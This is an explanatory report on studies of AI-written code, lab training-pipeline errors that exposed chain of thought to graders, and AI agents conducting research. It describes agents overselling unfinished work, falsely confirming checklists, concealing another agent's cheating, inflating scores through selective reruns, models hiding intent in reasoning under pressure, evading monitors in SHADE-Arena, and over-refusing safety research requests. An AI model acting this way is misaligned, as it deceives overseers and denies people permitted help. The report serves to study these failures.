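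This result doesn't rule out that AI-assisted code takes longer to extend. The confidence interval for the time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is about a fifth of the 173-minute median. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

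Another limitation is that developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI in the first phase. Those who preferred AI used it, and that group had more Java beginners. The random assignment in the second phase allows a fair comparison of the two sets of programs, but it can't prove that AI caused any difference between them. The statistical models adjust for Java skill, but not for every other way the groups might differ. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest, since the lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that produced the quality scores.

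When developers extended an AI-assisted solution, 55% of them made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of those who extended code written without AI. They usually did it by adding another branch to the search function, much as the agents in SlopCodeBench did. Developers who extended code written without AI more often introduced a different problem, passing many loose numbers and strings between functions. Neither problem measurably affected how long the developers took.

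The typical AI user added fewer lines in the first phase than the typical developer without AI (123 compared with 166). But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a library for styling web pages. Borg and colleagues warn that files that are each easy to read can still add up to a program too big to maintain comfortably. They couldn't test this with a single task on a small application.

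### Why do the findings differ?

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | AI tools | Period | What it measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Five assistants and agents | Up to early 2026 | Static warnings | Nothing |
| Xia and Miller | Agents | May 2025 to May 2026 | Later changes and fixes | Human lines in the same project |
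| He and colleagues | Cursor | January 2024 to August 2025 | Warnings, complexity, output | Similar projects |
| Borg and colleagues | Mostly autocomplete and chat | October 2024 to January 2025 | Time to extend the code | Code written without AI |

Developers using an autocomplete tool read a few suggested lines at a time, whereas an agent can change dozens of files without supervision. The developers in the recipe experiment had to understand their program well enough to assemble it, which may be why the developers who later took it over had no trouble with it. Rahman and colleagues found that supervised tools did better than Devin in many analyses, which fits this explanation, but the evidence on Devin is too weak to confirm it.

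Static warnings and repair time measure different things. In the recipe experiment, AI-assisted code had more of one kind of complexity but didn't take detectably longer to extend. A project can therefore have 30% more warnings without taking 30% more time to maintain, and a serious design mistake may produce no warnings.

The choice of projects affects the results too. Xia and Miller included only projects with at least three months of pull requests from agents. This excludes teams that disliked an agent's code and gave up after a few weeks, which probably makes agents look better. Studies of merged code also leave out code that reviewers rejected.

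All of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. Even Xia and Miller's data ends in May 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.1 or 5.2. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes per line, but they also write more lines at a time, and developers such as Willison now read less of the code. We can't tell from this data which of these changes matters most.

### Does AI-written code cost more to maintain?

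The recipe experiment gives the best evidence on code that a developer writes with an assistant, because it is the only one of these studies that measured how long a new developer takes to make a change. It found no detectable increase in that time, but it covered only short tasks on a small program and was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment with code from today's agents. Xia and Miller's study is the closest evidence, because it compared agents with people inside the same projects and looked at real changes instead of warnings. Agents' code probably needs somewhat more bug fixing, perhaps 13 extra lines per 1,000 in the first six months, but it isn't clear that it needs more maintenance overall. These line counts may not reflect the effort involved, though, because a one-line fix can take five minutes or two days to find.

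Counting fixes has another limitation for research code. A bug gets fixed only if somebody notices it, so a line that causes a silent error can remain unchanged. In a study that counts fixes, that line would look like code that needed no maintenance.

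## How much of the labs' code does AI write, and what can a hidden error do?

Anthropic and Google report that AI now writes most of their new code. Their figures don't show how much of the training code AI writes, or how many mistakes that code contains. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each disclosed a silent training error that affected models they released to the public.

### What Anthropic counts

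In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. In March, it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate was also somewhat too high.

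The share also depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the records have gaps and some of the other lines came from automatic generators.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a similar gap in late 2025. It estimates that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code of any use, including scripts that ran only once. Redwood based this partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff.

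The wider count matters for research because a mistake in unmerged code can still change a result. A researcher may have an agent write a script to clean one dataset, run it once and never merge it. A reviewer who checks only merged changes would miss any mistake in that script.

### How good is the code?

Many people at Anthropic thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. The company expected it to be better within the year. These are staff impressions, and Anthropic doesn't describe a blind comparison or a timed test like the recipe experiment. It doesn't appear to have published a later assessment of quality. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure the company gave in September, but that figure doesn't measure the code's quality.

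As evidence that the code works, Anthropic says its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections.

This is a reasonable way to score the repair of a visible fault, such as a broken button. But a session can also count as a success when the agent introduces a silent error, because nobody notices the error and corrects it during the session. Corrections may also become rarer because people read less of the code. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company says human review has become a bottleneck, even though an automated Claude reviewer now reads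 proposed changes before they merge.

### Figures from Google, OpenAI and Meta

AI was generating 75% of Google's new code by spring 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says its engineers review this code.

Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes in October still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI could still have written most of the code. For example, if an engineer rejects an agent's first plan and the agent then writes all the code for a better one, a person steered the change even though AI wrote all of it.

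Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents were automating some parts of it. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. That help includes debugging and training.

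OpenAI has emphasized the pace of research rather than the share of code that AI writes. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Several teams had also stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work. This saves time, but experienced engineers now spot a second problem less often while helping with the first.

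OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) calls the agents' abilities "jagged". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. So an overall success rate is a poor guide to how an agent will do on any particular part of the system.

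### Which parts did AI write?

Suppose a lab merges 10,000 lines of code in a week. Of these, 9,800 are for dashboards, internal tools and tests, and the other 200 determine how a training run scores the model's answers. If AI wrote 8,000 of the lines, its share is 80% whether it wrote all 200 scoring lines or none of them. But while a mistake in a dashboard may only make a chart wrong, a mistake in the scoring lines can affect every model the lab trains with them.

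None of the published figures for the share of code written by AI separates training code from other code, but agents do work on training code. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk of Mythos Preview acting against its developers' wishes, says the company uses the model widely in research, model training and security. In some of this work, people check on the model only occasionally.

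Code of little value can also raise AI's share. AI makes such code very easy to produce, as Redwood Research points out, so a company can end up with far more AI-written lines but only slightly more useful output. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed contributions to OpenAI's Codex repository, warns that longer or more complex contributions aren't necessarily more valuable.

Targets for AI use can push the share of AI-written code up further. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal documents in which Meta expected 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than three quarters of their committed code in the first half of 2026. An engineer with such a target has a reason to use an agent even for a two-line change. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write.

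### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, text that works through a problem, before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task, called an episode. Anthropic aims to keep the chain of thought away from the grader. In April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes.

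The error was limited to three kinds of task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases, the code passed the reasoning to a preference model, a model trained to score the quality of responses. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic doesn't give separate shares for them.

This matters because developers read the chain of thought to find out what a model is trying to do. Suppose a model can't get a spreadsheet formula to work, so it types in the totals that the checker expects. In one episode it writes in its chain of thought, "I'll fake the totals so the check passes." In another it does the same thing but writes only, "Filling in the totals." A grader that sees only the spreadsheet gives both episodes the same score. A grader that also reads the reasoning may give the first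 a lower score, and training then makes the model more likely to write the second kind of reasoning. The model still cheats, but developers can no longer tell from its chain of thought.

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers deliberately penalised a model's "bad thoughts". The penalties didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and the model learned to hide its intent. The accidental pressure in Anthropic's training was probably much weaker, since its graders weren't checking for bad thoughts.

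### How one extra field can pass every test

Here is an invented training pipeline with twelve types of task. Eleven of them use the first function below to prepare what the grader sees, and the twelfth, office work, has its own:

```python
def grader_input(episode):
    return {"task": episode.task, "answer": episode.answer}

def office_grader_input(episode):
    return vars(episode)
```

The second function sends every field in the episode's record. When a developer wrote it, a record had only two fields, the task and the answer, so both functions gave the same result. Months later, somebody added the chain of thought to the record so that researchers could read it in the logs. The first function ignored the new field, but the second sent it to the grader. If all twelve types are equally common, the grader receives the chain of thought in one episode out of twelve, or about 8%.

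The pipeline has a test that the grader receives exactly two fields. The test covers only the shared function, so it passes for all eleven types that use that function. The office tasks have their own tests, which check that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Right answers still score higher, so these tests pass too. The grader is a language model that can read almost any text, so an extra paragraph doesn't make it crash.

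The problem wouldn't show up in a graph of the average reward either. Suppose that reading the reasoning lowers the score by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 2% of the affected episodes. The average reward across the whole run falls by only 0.083 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.0008. Ordinary variation between batches would easily hide a change that small.

The change that caused the error also looked harmless. A reviewer would see one new field added for the logs, and would have to know about a function in another file to spot the problem.

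Anthropic hasn't published the cause of its error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any group could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. The post calls this wild speculation.

Before using its training tasks, Anthropic checked them for ways to hack the reward and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and it fixed numerous problems. But a task can pass both checks even if its grader reads text it shouldn't.

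### A crash that took two hours to solve

By contrast, Claude quickly diagnosed an obvious failure at Anthropic, where a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

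Claude could tell the result of each test because the job either crashed or kept running. An agent that tried the same method on the invented pipeline would learn nothing, because the jobs finish normally whichever setting it changes. People easily notice tens of thousands of crashed jobs, but nobody would have asked an agent to investigate the invented pipeline, where no jobs crash.

Researchers can create a clear signal for this particular error. Redwood Research suggests taking random episodes, changing only the chain of thought, and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader must be reading the reasoning. An agent could then find the faulty function much as Claude found the debugging flag. But somebody has to think of the error first, and this test wouldn't reveal, for example, a wrong answer key.

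### How long did the errors go unnoticed?

Anthropic doesn't say when its error began or how it was discovered, but the error went unnoticed long enough to affect three models. Anthropic had already found a different error that exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. It reported that smaller error in the model's system card, the document it publishes about a new model's testing and safety, apparently without knowing that a much larger one had affected the same model. Redwood argues that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to change its process to prevent anything similar from happening again.

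Graders had also seen the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. This seems to have happened because it was unclear whether preventing it was a priority, so the case is not evidence about faulty code.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when graders read the chain of thought, and ran it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that this had happened in some of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. Neither OpenAI's staff nor outside researchers had noticed the problem from the models' behaviour.

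A simpler check could have found Anthropic's larger error. Redwood says that someone who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have spotted it. If a share *p* of episodes is affected, the chance that *n* random ones include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Error | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Opus 4.6 error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |
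| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% |

If 0.01% of episodes contain the error, a reader would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one that does. For rare errors, Redwood suggests concentrating on parts of training with an unusually large effect, such as the end. The reader also has to know that the chain of thought shouldn't be there, because someone checking only whether the scores were right could read all 100 episodes and find nothing wrong.

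Redwood thinks it would have taken a few hours to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that caught most faulty tasks before training. This is an outsider's estimate, made with hindsight.

Some pipeline faults do show up in a model's behaviour. Anthropic noticed that Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced this to an imbalance between two or more sets of training data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. But people are much more likely to notice that a model is refusing reasonable requests than that it has stopped mentioning something in its reasoning.

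### Did the exposure change the models?

OpenAI concluded that its error was unlikely to have done much damage. It found no easily measurable difference in the rewards when the grader could read the chain of thought. The models' monitorability score, which measures how well a reader can detect certain behaviour from the chain of thought, also stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

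Redwood Research mostly agreed, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the discovery. Its main reservation is that the first comparison was too coarse. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of episodes even if neither reads the reasoning. With that much disagreement, OpenAI couldn't have detected that reading the reasoning had changed a grader's scores in 1% of episodes.

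A much smaller effect could still matter. If a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those, it does so in 15 of every million episodes overall (1.5% × 0.1%). Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, which looks like an arithmetic error. A large training run may contain enough of these episodes to teach the model not to mention such desires. The monitorability score wouldn't change, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

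OpenAI also deliberately graded chains of thought in experiments. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties. But a model might learn to leave out a rare admission more quickly than it learns to sound confident, and OpenAI didn't test that.

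Anthropic is less certain about its own models, and says the error may plausibly have affected how well Mythos Preview can keep a secret or reason without showing it. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error isn't a good explanation for the whole rise, because it also affected Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor. Mythos Preview is also far more capable in general, which could account for the rise.

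In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model still solved them as well as before. This suggests that the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. The test doesn't show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

The most direct way to measure the damage would be to retrain the model without the error and compare the two versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant. This would be very expensive for the largest models.

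Fixing the code also doesn't fix a model that has already been trained. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, so a habit that one model picks up from a faulty grader can pass to the next even after the grader is fixed. If a bug makes a model behave slightly oddly, later training will tend to remove whatever looks bad, and may leave a less visible problem in place.

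Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and Redwood suspects that these incidents contribute less to that difference than other parts of Anthropic's training, such as rewarding good answers, which also changes how the model writes its reasoning. Redwood adds that preventing this error wasn't a top priority for Anthropic, because its safety assessment for Mythos Preview didn't depend much on reading the chain of thought.

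### Did AI write the faulty code?

Neither Anthropic's report nor Redwood's two posts attribute these errors to AI-written code. Claude was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code by late 2025, so it could have written the faulty lines, but a person can just as easily pass an extra field to a grader. The incidents show how an error in a training pipeline can escape notice, whoever wrote the code.

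Anthropic doesn't attribute the other problems in its report to AI-written code either. While developing Mythos Preview, the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks at the model's level of ability, but it said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more of their development to AI. It argues that today's models mainly optimize for what training might check, so they are likely to miss a requirement that nobody tests. In the invented pipeline, an agent asked to add reasoning to the logs would add it and pass all the tests, but miss such a requirement.

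Agents could also make these errors easier to catch. Anthropic's staff already use Claude to build tools and do clean-up work that they would otherwise not have done. If an agent can build Redwood's test in an afternoon, a lab has little reason not to run it on every training task.

The companies may be able to find out whether AI wrote the faulty lines. Anthropic already records which merged code Claude wrote, though with gaps, so it could look up the change that first exposed the chain of thought. It could do the same for other serious errors and compare Claude's share of those errors with Claude's share of the training code.

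## Can results be trusted when an agent wrote the experiment?

In 2026, a hobbyist AI researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 run an experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agent worked for about 36 hours on a single GPU, with its user present for only a couple of those hours. It produced a huge amount of output, and the user abandoned the project because they couldn't be confident in any of it.

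The experiment was about soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that researchers adjust by training and feed to a model in place of text. Soft prompts can steer a model, but people can't read them. The user wanted to know whether software could break one down into a weighted mix of ordinary text prompts, and how faithful that mix would be. The results suggested that this partly works.

When the user compared parts of the agent's solid-looking research log with the scripts, some descriptions only loosely matched what the scripts did. The agent had also skipped obvious follow-up tests without saying so. Even so, most of the work the user checked had no obvious mistakes.

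### Why a few surprises were enough

Suppose a result depends on ten scripts, and spot checks suggest that each has a 90% chance of doing what the log describes. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one script probably does something else. The spot checks don't show which one, and the user can't know whether the difference is harmless until they find it.

The experiment had no known correct answers to check the results against, so the user had to read the scripts. If there were 40 scripts and each took half an hour, reading them would take 20 hours. The user had three to five hours a week for such projects, so checking a day and a half of the agent's work would take at least four weeks.

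Whoever reviews the code also has to be able to recognise a mistake. The user wasn't an expert in all the techniques involved, and found it far harder to review the agent's code in an unfamiliar field than in a codebase they knew well. A specialist might have saved the project, and the results may even have been right.

### How an evaluation can report half the danger

A small gap between a description and a script can change a result completely. In this invented evaluation, researchers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests to find out how often it answers them. The model has to end each reply with a closing marker, and an agent has written this function to decide which replies count:

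```python
def gave_dangerous_answer(reply):
    text = text_before_closing_marker(reply)
    if text is None:
        return False
    return judge(text)
```

If a reply has no closing marker, `text` is empty and the function returns `False`, as it does for a refusal. Otherwise, a grader reads the text and decides. The harness also limits reply length, and half of the model's dangerous answers hit the limit before reaching the marker.

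| What the model did | Number of requests | How the harness counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 880 | Refusals |
| Answered in full | 60 | Dangerous answers |
| Answered, but hit the length limit | 60 | Refusals |

The model answered 120 of the dangerous requests, or 12%, but the harness reports 6%. As with the chain-of-thought errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, nothing crashes. The agent then copies the 6% figure from the script's output into its log.

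Leaving out the unreadable replies barely helps, because it gives 60 out of 940, or 6.4%, which is almost as wrong. Refusals are short and rarely hit the limit, while instructions for something dangerous tend to be long, so the harness loses mainly harmful replies. A better harness would report the 60 unreadable replies separately. The researchers would then know that the true rate is between 6% and 12%, and they could read a few of the 60 to estimate it more closely.

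The same bug can also create a false discovery. Suppose the researchers try a new kind of safety training, and the retrained model still answers 120 requests, but its answers are longer and 90 of them hit the limit. The harness now reports 3%. The researchers conclude that the training halved the danger, but it only made the answers longer.

Errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. Liu gives the example of a harness that recognises refusals by searching for the word "cannot". A model that replies "I will not help you" has refused, but the harness marks the reply as unsafe.

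A person could write either of these bugs. But someone who wrote `return False` had to decide how to handle unreadable replies, and may remember that decision when the result looks surprisingly good. If an agent wrote the line and didn't record the decision in its log, nobody knows there was a decision to question.

### Agents that oversell unfinished work

Ryan Greenblatt thinks agents tend to make their work look better than it is. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large, difficult projects. The agents often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down problems or didn't mention them.

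Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and test some variations. The reversal curse is the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. Greenblatt told the agent to work on its own and complete the task thoroughly, but it often skipped substantial parts or did less than he had asked, and its output didn't mention this.

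The agents usually skipped the parts that were harder or more likely to go wrong, especially when a program couldn't easily check them. This is worse for research than skipping parts at random, because the test most likely to fail may also be the one that would show a finding is false. The remaining results can then look more convincing than the full experiment would have.

Greenblatt could usually get the truth by asking for it. If he asked whether the agent had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. In another project, agents wrote questions that were each meant to require several steps of reasoning. For example, to say where the author of *Dracula* was born, a model first has to work out who the author was. But the agents' questions gave away the answer to an intermediate step, as if they had asked where Bram Stoker, the author of *Dracula*, was born.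 When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and implied that it was fine, but when he asked whether there were any issues, it spotted the flaw immediately.

Researchers won't always think to ask the right question, and agents don't reliably ask it of one another. Greenblatt once had several agents try separately to raise a score, then told another agent to describe and merge their approaches. One approach had scored well by blatantly cheating. The merging agent knew this and said so when asked, but didn't point it out in its summary. Greenblatt wasted time having it merge and tune approaches that included the fake one.

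He suspects that agents joining a project later often fail to report cheating partly because they believe the earlier agents' write-ups. A new session depends on these write-ups, so one overstated result can become the starting point for the next experiment. A separate reviewing agent helps, but write-ups can mislead it too.

Greenblatt tried several remedies. In one, he gave the agent a checklist and didn't let it stop until it printed a sentence confirming that it had completed every item. The agent sometimes printed the sentence when items were still unfinished. He eventually found a combination of smaller tasks, checklists and reviewers that mostly solved the problem, though it slowed the work and made the output more bloated.

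He guesses that graders couldn't properly check the harder tasks during training, and so rewarded work that merely looked complete. He doesn't think the agents are deliberately sabotaging the work.

Greenblatt's account is one heavy user's experience. He doesn't count how often each problem occurred or compare agents with human researchers. He gives agents unusually hard tasks and lets them run alone for a long time, and he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see these problems much less. His evidence also comes mostly from two models. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5. He saw more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had also started giving agents tasks that made cheating more likely.

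Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as those where experts often disagree. Many new experiments are this hard to check.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

A more systematic test found that agents reported their results honestly but still did poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but that were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which therefore couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on the same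 questions, then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing them for the conference.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables has shifted from the data it started with. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. This was better than expected, as nine of 11 collaborators had predicted before the experiment that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

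The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Their main objections were to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a shift from signals inside the model. None worked, and it concluded that no such signal could help, though the failure of a few methods doesn't rule out others. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

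Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to early decisions in each project. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

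The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each had a reviewing agent that read the finished draft and never recommended acceptance. It raised Nguyen's objection that six failed measures don't establish that nothing works. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have run a better experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw logs and all the committed code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents began with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

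This is a much more favourable picture of the agents' honesty than Greenblatt's. The difference could be because Kirgis and colleagues used a later model, because their agents were reviewed repeatedly and told explicitly to verify results, or because the number of runs was small.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. But when the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex, they saw many of the same failures.

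### How lucky runs became a discovery

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test with a more definite measure of success (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for improving a model after its initial training, and compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

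Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from reruns that Epoch AI excluded. Without those reruns, and after similar amounts of training time, it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain this.

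Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and chance typically moves each run's score up or down by about a point. If an agent makes 20 runs and reports the best, it can expect a score of almost 52. The code would be correct and the score real, even though the method does nothing.

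The agents' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new methods in detail, though the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence could still wrongly conclude that the agents had made a discovery.

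Two newer models had probably seen SDPO in their training data, so Epoch AI used them to test whether knowing the idea was enough. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up never mentioned the method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several negative results. Neither model fully matched the original result.

Fable 5.1's failure is especially informative because SDPO is known to work, so something must have been wrong with the attempt, whether in the code, the settings or the amount of testing. If nobody had published the method, the same negative results would have looked like evidence against the idea. A faulty implementation can therefore lead researchers to abandon a good idea, and they would have no reason to look for the fault.

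### Was the problem the code or the judgement?

An agent wrote the code in all of these cases, unlike the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the author is unknown. But the code was seldom the main problem.

| Case | Code | Judgement | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability experiment | Some scripts differed from the log | Obvious follow-up tests missing | Gaps not mentioned |
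| Greenblatt's projects | A flawed set of questions, among other faults | Hard parts skipped | Unfinished work oversold |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Experiments ran as intended | Weak data, ideas dropped too early | Honest but hard to follow |
| Epoch AI, first two models | Training ran, but the methods added little | Effort spent on lucky reruns | Reruns and earlier work played down |

The table probably makes the code look better than it was, because bad judgement is easier to find than coding errors. Nguyen needed only the paper to see that its conclusion didn't follow from the experiments, but he would have needed the code to see that a function counted unreadable replies as refusals. Kirgis and colleagues did read the agents' code, but they were looking for cheating, not checking that every line calculated the right thing. So these studies show that agents can run complex experiments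 without getting stuck, but not how many silent errors those experiments contained.

Bad judgement can also make silent errors harder to find. An agent that settles on one small dataset after five hours has far fewer chances to notice a strange number than a researcher who tests an idea on several kinds of data.

### How honest agents could produce a wrong safety case

The consequences are most serious when the experiments are about safety. Some researchers hope AI agents will do much of the research needed to make later, more capable models safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that relying on agents in this way could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model, even if none of the agents are trying to deceive anyone.

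They focus on the safety case, an argument with evidence that a model is safe to release. They start by distinguishing crisp tasks, which have a clear standard of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Whether a proof is valid is a crisp question, but reasonable experts may disagree about how well somebody has done a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't explain how. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong.

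Many tasks in safety research are difficult in this way because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge from the results how a powerful model would behave. If people train agents on their own flawed judgements, the agents will repeat the flaws, and the same people won't notice them when they review the agents' work.

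Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons an agent's errors may be harder to spot. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, in an experiment on whether a model is scheming, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and in future some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

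A safety case can fail even if every experiment in it reports its uncertainty correctly. Suppose a laboratory runs ten experiments on a model, each with a 30% chance of missing a serious danger. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But suppose all ten use the same evaluation harness, and there is a 5% chance that the harness has a bug that makes any model look safe. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Even if each report mentioned the 5% risk, someone who treated the ten risks as independent would be far too confident.

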